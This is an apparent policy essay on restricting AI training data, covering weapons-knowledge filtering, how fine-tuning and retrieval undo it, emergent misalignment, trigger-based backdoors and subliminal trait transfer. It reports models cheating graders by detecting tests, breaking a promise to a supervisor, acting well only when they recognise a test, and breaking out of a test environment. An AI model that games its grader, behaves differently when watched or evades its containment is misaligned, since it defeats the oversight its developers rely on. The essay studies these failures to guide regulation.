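Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 percent of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest, but the drop in performance on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. Neither filter had much effect on performance on other proteins.

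The largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on predicting the effects of viral mutations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship with the measured effects and 1 means a perfect match. Without viral proteins in the training data, the largest model scored only 0.071 higher than the smallest. For non-viral mutations, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

However, a single family of viruses accounted for about 78 percent of the decline in the largest filtered model's ability to predict viral proteins. The unfiltered models had been best at predicting this family, so performance on it had more room to fall. The average result may therefore overstate how much the filter would hinder work on other viruses.

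The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. At the rental price the researchers assumed, the computing time would cost roughly:

| Weights in the model | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million | $1 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

If the cost kept rising at this rate, restoring a model 100 times the size of the largest one would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000. The evidence for this forecast is weak because it comes from three sizes of one kind of model. A cost in that range might deter an amateur but probably wouldn't deter a well-funded group.

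Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found in their protein study that larger models needed a larger share. These results conflict less than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, but Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, so a smaller share could still be a larger amount.

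Protein data is also easier for an attacker to find than good text about weapons, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support to data controls, because filtering out some viral families mostly affected performance on those families. A model therefore doesn't seem to make up for missing data about one family by learning from others.

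### What developers do

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained new models on what remained (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They report that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33 percent, measured relative to random guessing, with no loss of useful abilities.

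Accuracy fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent with filtering. If guessing scores 25 percent, that is a drop from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, or one third. Even the unfiltered model scored low on the subject, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would lower the accuracy of a model that scores high without it.

Most leading developers do some filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. But when O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' public statements in 2025, they found no precise account of what the companies had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 for a new language model, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training data, but leaves filters for particular harms to future work. A developer that says it "filters harmful content" may therefore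 have removed pornography and phone numbers but not weapons research.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave a more useful account of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and tested the model with and without this change. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

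| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that pushed hacking ability beyond what already existed, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It succeeded relative to DeepSeek's model, because K3.1 Pro scored lower than that model after the removal and would have scored higher without it. The share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed also doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

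The removal achieved much less when measured against the predecessor, K3. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The removal prevented 9.5 points of this increase, or about a sixth. The other 47.7 points came from training that Moonshot had tried to clear of hacking material.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking ability had grown as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general data and security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

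The comparison doesn't strictly test pretraining filtering. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining. Filtering from the start might have lowered the score further.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Suppose 500 documents in a training collection contain a particular fact, and a model could not infer it from the other documents. A filter with 98 percent recall would remove 490 of the 500 and leave ten, which may be too few for the model to learn the fact reliably.

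Suppose 5 million documents teach a model to follow what a program does with its input, and 200,000 of them are about computer security. Even a filter that removed all the security documents would leave 4.8 million, or 96 percent, that teach the same skill. Programmers and attackers both need this skill to find flaws, whether they intend to repair or exploit them. To remove the skill, the developer would have to remove so much programming material that the model became bad at programming, one of its main uses.

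This probably explains much of the difference between the biology experiments and Moonshot's. The biology tests mostly required facts that only specialised documents contain. Moonshot's test required a model to analyse software and write working code, so ordinary programming practice helped.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a whole, including most of the material from which a model could have worked out a particular medical fact. A developer that removes only weapons information leaves in the surrounding chemistry and biology, from which a model might work out some of what was removed.

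A broad filter is more reliable than a narrow one but takes away more legitimate uses. A general assistant without medical knowledge would be safer in one respect but of little help to a nurse. Filtering is easiest to justify for a subject that few legitimate users need and that a model can't learn from material on other subjects. Some virology may meet these conditions, but programming doesn't.

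### How the missing knowledge can return

Filtering training data doesn't stop a user or a search tool from supplying the missing information at runtime. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts. Experts would know the answers, but other people would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Although the filtered models had never learned the facts in training, they did well when the prompt included the abstract.

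The invented rent company's weekly lookup left a similar gap. For a language model, the equivalent of the lookup may be the entire web.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a capable AI agent that can find dozens of papers, identify which ones conflict and explain the result to a beginner.

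A model may fill some gaps by reasoning, without any search. It might work out a missing fact from permitted textbooks, just as people can infer a removed family relationship from the relationships that remain. The filtering experiments provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because they used small models and mostly short questions. The most advanced models can work on a problem for hours, so a filter that worked in these experiments might fail with them.

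Later training can restore an ability even if none of the new data comes from the forbidden subject. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap between it and the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

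O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery when they trained their models on Wikipedia, probably because general articles don't reveal specialised facts about viruses, whereas many of the same physical principles determine how mutations affect viral and non-viral proteins. How well a filter's effect lasts through ordinary updates therefore depends on how much the new data has in common with the removed subject.

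Distillation from an unfiltered model can also restore the dangerous knowledge, so a developer would have to filter both that model's outputs and the reinforcement learning tasks.

### Filtering as one layer among several

Supporters of filtering reply that it can be combined with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues paired it with *circuit-breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its own internal processing of dangerous material. This stops the model from using a dangerous document placed in its prompt, which filtering alone does not prevent. Fine-tuning quickly disables circuit-breaking, but a filtered model resists fine-tuning.

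Filtering and circuit-breaking together resisted several kinds of attack better than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant documents. The fine-tuning presumably disabled the circuit-breaking, and the documents supplied what the filter had removed.

A developer that keeps the model's weights on its own servers can also monitor requests, block answers and control what the model's search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a system in which the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and only trusted users can connect it to a restricted database. A vaccine researcher could then get full help without everyone else getting the same access.

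Another approach keeps the knowledge but confines it to one part of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes methods that store what the model learns from dangerous material in chosen weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. Some of these methods still work when the developer has labelled only half of the harmful examples, because the model tends to store similar unlabelled material in the same place. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run can then produce two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

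Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes the weights. Users can run the model without monitoring, connect it to any search tool and train it on anything they have. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that remain, so it is more valuable for open-weight models, even though those are also the models on which attackers can undo it.

A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model under realistic conditions, with a search tool and after some hostile fine-tuning, and compare it with an unfiltered version. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the kind of comparison Moonshot published. Moonshot could do this fairly cheaply because it changed only the later stages of training. Testing the effect of filtering pretraining data would require training a second model from scratch, so developers of the largest models will probably have to compare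 smaller models and estimate how the effect changes with size.

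## Changing a model's behaviour by restricting its data

Regulators care about a model's conduct as well as its dangerous knowledge. They may want a model to report its mistakes honestly, for example, or to stay within the limits a user has set. Such conduct does not depend only on what the model knows, since a model can know how to break into a computer and still refuse, and one that knows very little can still mislead its users. Training data affects conduct too, but it is much harder to predict how a document will change a model's behaviour than which facts the model will learn from it.

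### When a narrow fault spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general.

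An inspector who read the data would have found the flawed code, but probably wouldn't have predicted that training on it would make the model hostile. In a second dataset, the users said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code had the same kind of flaws, yet the model trained on it didn't become hostile. A rule banning certain types of code would have treated the two datasets alike. A better rule would bar examples in which the assistant harms or deceives the user. To apply it, an inspector would have to read each request together with its answer.

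A model's bad behaviour can also stay hidden until something triggers it. In another version of the experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker, and the resulting model was hostile only when it saw that marker. Anyone testing the model without the marker would have missed the hostility, but someone reading the training data might have noticed that the marker and the flaws always appeared together.

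Even without a trigger, a short test can miss the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They also tried several learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. None of them clearly improved the model's general behaviour while teaching the task equally well, so a regulator probably can't solve the problem by prescribing how a company trains on bad data. Another finding could help inspectors. The model's internal calculations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it scored on them afterwards.

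### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when an inspector would find nothing in it to object to. Alex Cloud and co-authors (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in a set format and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

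Hostility, a more worrying trait, also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher had become hostile after training on insecure code, its students gave more hostile answers than the students of ordinary teachers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Neither people nor language models could reliably detect the traits by reading the numbers. But the transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different original models, apparently because the numbers carry a pattern that affects only models with closely related weights.

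*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that other researchers have found subliminal learning in Gemma, a small open-weight model. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights have less reason to worry about it. But the effect appeared most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to know whether the explanation applies to those models.

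A rule against this kind of transfer has to regulate where data comes from, because the data's content does not reveal the transfer. An order could bar a developer from training on the outputs of a related model that has failed a safety test and require the developer to record which model generated each synthetic dataset.

### Stories about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this material will act the way these texts describe AI acting.

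Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights. One model learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from the same text without most discussion of AI and without texts about other sinister non-human minds, which together made up about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

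The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to the model's own values instead of its developers'. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks.

| Training data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
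|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing texts helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers from the documents. It may still have learned to recognise which option sounds virtuous, and choosing that option in a two-option quiz is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

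The benefit lasted through later fine-tuning for safety and helpfulness. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues also didn't test whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily.

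An inspector can easily find stories about AI in a dataset but may misjudge their effect. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But some models stayed worse when the researchers added such documents later in training. Limiting stories about hostile robots in the training data could therefore have no effect or do harm. The experiment supports requiring good examples more than banning bad ones, but a requirement to add data isn't an input restriction, and the evidence from small models is too thin to justify such a requirement yet.

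### Why reinforcement learning weakens a data rule

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that checks answers or another model that judges them. The developer supplies the tasks and the grading rules, and the model generates most of the text it learns from.

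Suppose a model attempts a programming task 100 times, and each attempt that passes the grader's tests scores 1. In 10 attempts the model cheats by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, and all 10 pass. Of the 90 honest attempts, 45 pass. The average score is 0.55, so cheating scores 0.45 above average, while honest attempts score 0.05 below it on average. Training will therefore make cheating more common, even though neither the task nor the tests contain an example of it.

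The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how strongly each batch of training pushes a model towards a behaviour:

push = learning constant × share of attempts × average advantage

The advantage is how far the behaviour scores above the average, measured in standard deviations. Without the constant, the push towards cheating in the example is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If better data had reduced cheating to 1 percent of attempts before reinforcement learning began, the push would be about 0.01. Cheating would grow about nine times more slowly at first, but it would still grow as long as it scored above average. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer".

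Beam's developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped to predict its behaviour afterwards, although some behaviours became much more or less common during that training. Their predictions improved when they also considered how well each behaviour scored. A regulator who inspects only the earlier datasets would lack those scores and so could not predict the model's later behaviour as well.

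Training can make a trait more common even if the grader doesn't score it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each and rewarded only the quality of the action. A trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones, although the reward rule was the same in every run. Similarly, if a model's confident-sounding answers are more often correct, a grader that checks only correctness would make the model sound more confident, perhaps even when it is wrong, and nobody could tell this from reading the grading rule.

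More varied training may discourage tricks that fool only some graders, but working out what a grader rewards is useful on every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations, models mathematically why traits spread in reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. In an earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Removing texts about graders from the pretraining data might therefore only delay this.

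### Pleasing the grader

It is hard to tell whether a real model has learned to please its grader, because a model that has done so behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

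The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more across 14 coding tests. The results changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law.

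The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The documents described only what each party preferred, so an inspector would have found no examples of an AI lying in them. Changing the documents moved the early version's result by 16 points and the late version's by 78. A regulator who judged the documents by their effect on the early version would have badly underestimated their effect on the late one.

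Rewarding a model for cheating on tests seems to make this tendency stronger. The original open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 during a training course and didn't find it. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

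### Restricting tasks and rewards

For reinforcement learning, a rule-maker has to treat the tasks, the grading code and any instructions to a grading model as training inputs. An order could bar a developer from using a task once it knows that a model can score highly on it by cheating, or require that the grader give no credit to attempts that tamper with the tests. It should also require the developer to record every change to the grader, because changing one line can change which conduct is rewarded on thousands of tasks.

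Reading the grading code will reveal some loopholes, but models find others that the programmer didn't foresee. An inspector should therefore also read the model's attempts, starting with those that scored well. In the programming example, 10 of the 100 attempts were cheating, and all 10 passed, making up 18 percent of the 55 passing attempts. The developer has to save the attempts for the inspector.

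### Choosing between data rules and tests of conduct

Data restrictions can already help control a model's behaviour when an inspector can recognise the harmful material or trace it to its source. For example, a regulator could bar a company from fine-tuning a customer assistant on conversations in which its sales staff misled people. Checking the training data also helps guard against hidden triggers, since someone testing the model is unlikely to guess which input sets off the harmful behaviour.

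Checking for broader aims, such as honesty or respect for a user's limits, requires testing the finished model. The developer should run these tests after the last stage of training and repeat them whenever it changes the tasks or the grader in a later round. The tests also have to allow for models that behave well because they recognise a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, the prompt stated what the grader and the users each preferred, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users.

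An inspector with access to the weights could instead fine-tune two copies of the model on documents that make opposite claims, as those researchers did, and require both copies to meet the same standard. If the standard allowed a model to break at most 10 percent of its promises, the late version of o3 would pass when fine-tuned on the documents that say the grader rewards honesty and fail when fine-tuned on the others.

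## Applying data restrictions to frontier developers

In late 2026, the main rules on training data for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the European Union's AI Act, a voluntary EU code of practice that helps companies comply with it, and a California law, AB 2013. None of the three prohibits training on material because the material is dangerous, though privacy and copyright law can prohibit the use of particular data.

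### What the rules require

The AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even a free open-weight one, to publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training. The company must name the large public datasets it used, as well as any models on the EU market whose outputs it trained on. It must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. It can describe most private datasets in general terms, and it doesn't have to disclose what the model looks up at runtime.

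A developer that scraped 10 million domains would therefore list 1 million. A small virology site could easily be among the other 9 million, and a paper on a large publisher's site would appear only under the publisher's domain.

The Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but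 the Commission says the Office won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them took effect, and none came from a major developer. But the Commission couldn't yet impose fines, and models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

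The code's safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risks", and its drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to have such models. A company that signs the code promises to assess these risks, to release a model only if it judges them acceptable, and to report its safeguards to the AI Office. The code gives filtering training data as one example of a safeguard, but a company can choose others.

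California's training data law applies to generative AI systems released to the public since 2022. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (AGORA, 2024) lists twelve topics that a developer must cover on its website, including the sources of its data, whether it used synthetic data, and whether and why it cleaned the data. The law does not name an enforcer, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state will probably rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

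Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to overturn AB 2013. It told the court that the law would "eviscerate" the protection of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It also objects to being forced to speak about how it builds its models. A judge refused to suspend the law in March. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law still applies. An order that let only an inspector see the data would avoid much of the trade secret objection.

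### Why disclosure is a poor substitute

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It adds that without disclosure, nobody can tell whether a developer has removed the data. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but current laws require too little to show whether the data was removed.

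*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in such laws. One is the *specification gap* between a law's aim and the information it requires. To find out whether a developer trained on a particular document, an outsider needs at least a way to query the dataset, which no current law provides. A developer could answer California's question about data cleaning by writing only that it "removed harmful content". The EU form covers the removal of illegal content, but much of the biology that worries experts is legal to publish.

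The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare summaries of AI training data with nutrition labels. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels from 1998 to 2008. Training data summaries are harder to check because a laboratory can measure vitamin C, but nobody can measure how much virology went into a finished model. Developers also have a reason to disclose little, since a full account could help people sue them over copyright or privacy.

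The *impact gap* is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do. Consumers may not understand a summary, or may have no better model to choose. Developers can also comply by listing thousands of sources without saying which ones matter.

A data restriction doesn't depend on anyone reading a summary of the training data, because it changes the data directly. But it has the same enforcement problem as the disclosure laws, so it needs inspections that those laws don't provide.

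### Proposals for binding limits

In the journal *Science* in February 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and other researchers proposed controlling access to the most dangerous biological data through a series of "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that links genetic changes in dangerous viruses to traits such as how easily they spread.

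This approach puts the duty on the people who hold the data, who are easier to identify than everyone who might train on it. Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments also lend it some support. But it can't withdraw data that is already public, and it would slow down researchers who need the new data for vaccines.

A regulator could instead require developers to filter their training data, which the EU code makes optional. The argument for this is strongest in biology, where filtering has worked best. The main objection is that a broad filter also removes harmless documents, which is a loss to science. The restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest for trusted users would reduce that loss.

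Another option is a list of approved categories of data. In *Smart Data Portfolios*, Yalta and Yalta (2026) propose that regulators decide which categories a company may use, limit each one's share of the training data and cap the overall risk. The company would choose the most useful mixture within those limits, much as a bank chooses investments within its supervisor's limits. The proposal is mainly for institutions that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant credit. An unbalanced mixture of data can make those decisions unfair.

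Limits on a category's share of the training data would be much less useful against dangerous knowledge. If a frontier developer has 10 billion documents, a limit of 0.1 percent would still allow 10 million documents about making weapons, far more than a model needs to learn the subject. A complete ban on the category would avoid this, but web text isn't sorted by category, so the developer would still need a filter.

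Regulators could also wait for an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office can now order corrective measures or require a company to withdraw a model. It could perhaps order a developer to remove hacking material from its training data, which Moonshot did voluntarily for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

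After an incident, a regulator has evidence of harm, so a strict order is easier to justify and target. But by then people may have downloaded the weights. The Hugging Face case involved the models' conduct as well as their skill, and a data restriction is a weak remedy for conduct.

Evasion abroad is a problem for all four proposals. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models there, but a developer can stay out of the EU. No order can recover downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro or its rivals. Restricting one developer's data therefore reduces the danger only if its model would otherwise be more dangerous than the open-weight models already available, and only until newer ones catch up.

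### How a frontier developer differs from RealPage

The RealPage decree was workable partly because the Justice Department could name the forbidden data, find it in structured records and say what the software used it for. The department also dealt with only one company, whose models were cheap to retrain. Frontier developers differ from RealPage on each point, though some kinds of data are easier to restrict than others.

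The rent in a competitor's signed lease is easy to recognise, but to restrict dangerous web text, a drafter has to describe its content and a classifier has to apply that description. If 100,000 of the developer's 10 billion documents are dangerous, a filter that catches 98 percent of them misses 2,000. A list of forbidden sources wouldn't catch synthetic text that repeats the same information under a new title. An order can easily name a model whose outputs the developer may not use, or a website its search tool may not open, but other models and websites may provide the same information.

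RealPage's database has a column for the date each lease ends, but web text often has no reliable date or owner. Even large companies may struggle to say what data they trained on. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, and the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Synthetic data is easier to trace because the developer can record the model and prompt that produced it. If the model belongs to another company, though, its training data may be secret. Search tools can log every page they open.

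A data restriction is easier to apply when the data has a known use. RealPage's software used competing landlords' lease data to recommend rents, so an inspector can remove that data and check whether the recommended rents change. The use of a virology paper in training data collected from the web is less clear, since it might help a model design vaccines, translate medical terms or assist an attacker. Synthetic data often has a clearer purpose because the developer usually generates it to teach a particular skill, although training on another model's answers can copy many skills at once. When a model searches for information while answering a request, the request often reveals the purpose, so a rule can treat an approved laboratory differently from an anonymous user.

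An order against RealPage reached the software that many landlords shared, but an order against one frontier developer doesn't bind its competitors, even though they may scrape the same websites. If the developer makes its own synthetic data, the order can cover the whole process, but it can cover only part of it if the developer buys the data or trains on a foreign company's model. Customers can also connect the model to their own search tools.

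The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Retraining a model at that threshold would take about 6.9 million hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Retraining a model that used 50 times as much computation would cost about $700 million. If the forbidden material came from synthetic data or another model's outputs late in training, the developer may be able to return to an earlier copy of the weights for much less. Blocking a search tool requires no retraining.

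An order restricting data is easiest to apply to runtime search and to data the developer generates itself. The regulator has to restrict web text before pretraining, because correcting a mistake afterwards may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A specimen order

The following order is hypothetical, and its numbers are only a starting point. It concerns methods for making human viruses more dangerous, a narrow subject that few users need.

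1. *Definition.* "Restricted Material" means text, data or code that explains how to make a virus that infects humans spread more easily, cause more deaths or resist immunity or treatment, in enough detail to help someone do so. It includes translations, summaries and AI-generated restatements with the same detail. It excludes ordinary news reports and public health advice.
2. *Training.* The Company must not knowingly train a model on Restricted Material at any stage. Before each training run, it must pass all the data through a filter that meets paragraph 5, including synthetic data and other models' outputs.
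3. *Runtime.* The Company must block Restricted Material in search results and uploaded files, unless the user works for a laboratory that the Authority has approved.
4. *Records.* For each training run, the Company must record the source and digital fingerprint of every dataset, the version of the filter, what it removed, and which models generated any synthetic data. It must keep the records and the data for five years.
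5. *Checks.* The Authority must test the filter on 500 original documents and 500 restatements that the Company has not seen. The filter must catch at least 95 percent of each group. The Authority may also inspect the training data and repeat parts of the training.
6. *Capability test.* Before release and after each major update, independent testers must give harmless practice tasks to two groups of people with basic biology training. One group uses the model with its search tool and the other uses only a web search. The Company must not release the model if the first group completes over 10 percentage points more of the tasks. If the Company plans to publish the weights, the testers must first fine-tune the model on public material with a computing budget of $10,000.
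7. *Breach.* The Company must report a breach within three days of discovering it. If the model then fails the capability test, the Company must suspend public access and correct, retrain or delete the model within 90 days. The Authority may fine the Company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for a deliberate breach or missing records.

The filter test is necessary because reading random samples of the training data would reveal little. If 2,000 dangerous documents remained among 10 billion, an inspector who read a million at random would probably find none. Testing the filter on known examples is far more informative, because a filter that catches 98 percent of dangerous documents would almost always meet the 95 percent standard, and one that catches only 92 percent would almost always fail.

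The EU might be able to impose some of these terms as corrective measures, but AB 2013 doesn't give California that power.

### Testing the order against three failures

Suppose the Company's filter passes the test but misses 2,000 restricted documents, and an engineer finds some of them after the model's release. This is an *accidental inclusion*. Under the FTC's usual "in whole or in part" wording, the Company would have to destroy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of 0.00002 percent of its training documents. Under the specimen order, the Company reports the discovery and repeats the capability test. If the model passes, the Company can keep it and leave the documents out of the next model.

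This is a sensible result, but it gives the Company little reason to look for its own mistakes. The Authority should therefore run newer filters over the stored data each year. It should also be able to fine a company that ignored earlier warnings about the same source, even if the model passes.

Next, suppose the Company asks another developer's model to write 50 million science questions and answers, and 30,000 of them explain restricted methods in new words. Each of those 30,000 is a *synthetic restatement*. The specimen order's definition covers restatements, and the order includes a test of whether the filter can detect them.

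The filter will still have trouble detecting a method that is spread over many answers, each harmless by itself. The capability test might catch what the filter misses. If people complete 20 percent of the practice tasks with a web search and 35 percent with the model, the Company can't release the model because the difference is 15 points. The records would then help the Company find the set of questions responsible and return to the weights saved before that stage of training. The test would fail if the practice tasks didn't require the skills the model had learned, so the testers need to change the tasks regularly.

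The order works less well when a customer fine-tunes a model. Suppose a drug company uploads 40,000 laboratory reports to the Company's fine-tuning service, and 200 of them contain Restricted Material. Paragraph 3 requires the Company to block such uploads, but that paragraph is in the order's runtime section, and the Company could argue that the customer did the training. Adding this sentence to paragraph 2 would settle the question: "The Company is responsible for all training on its computers, including training that a customer requests."

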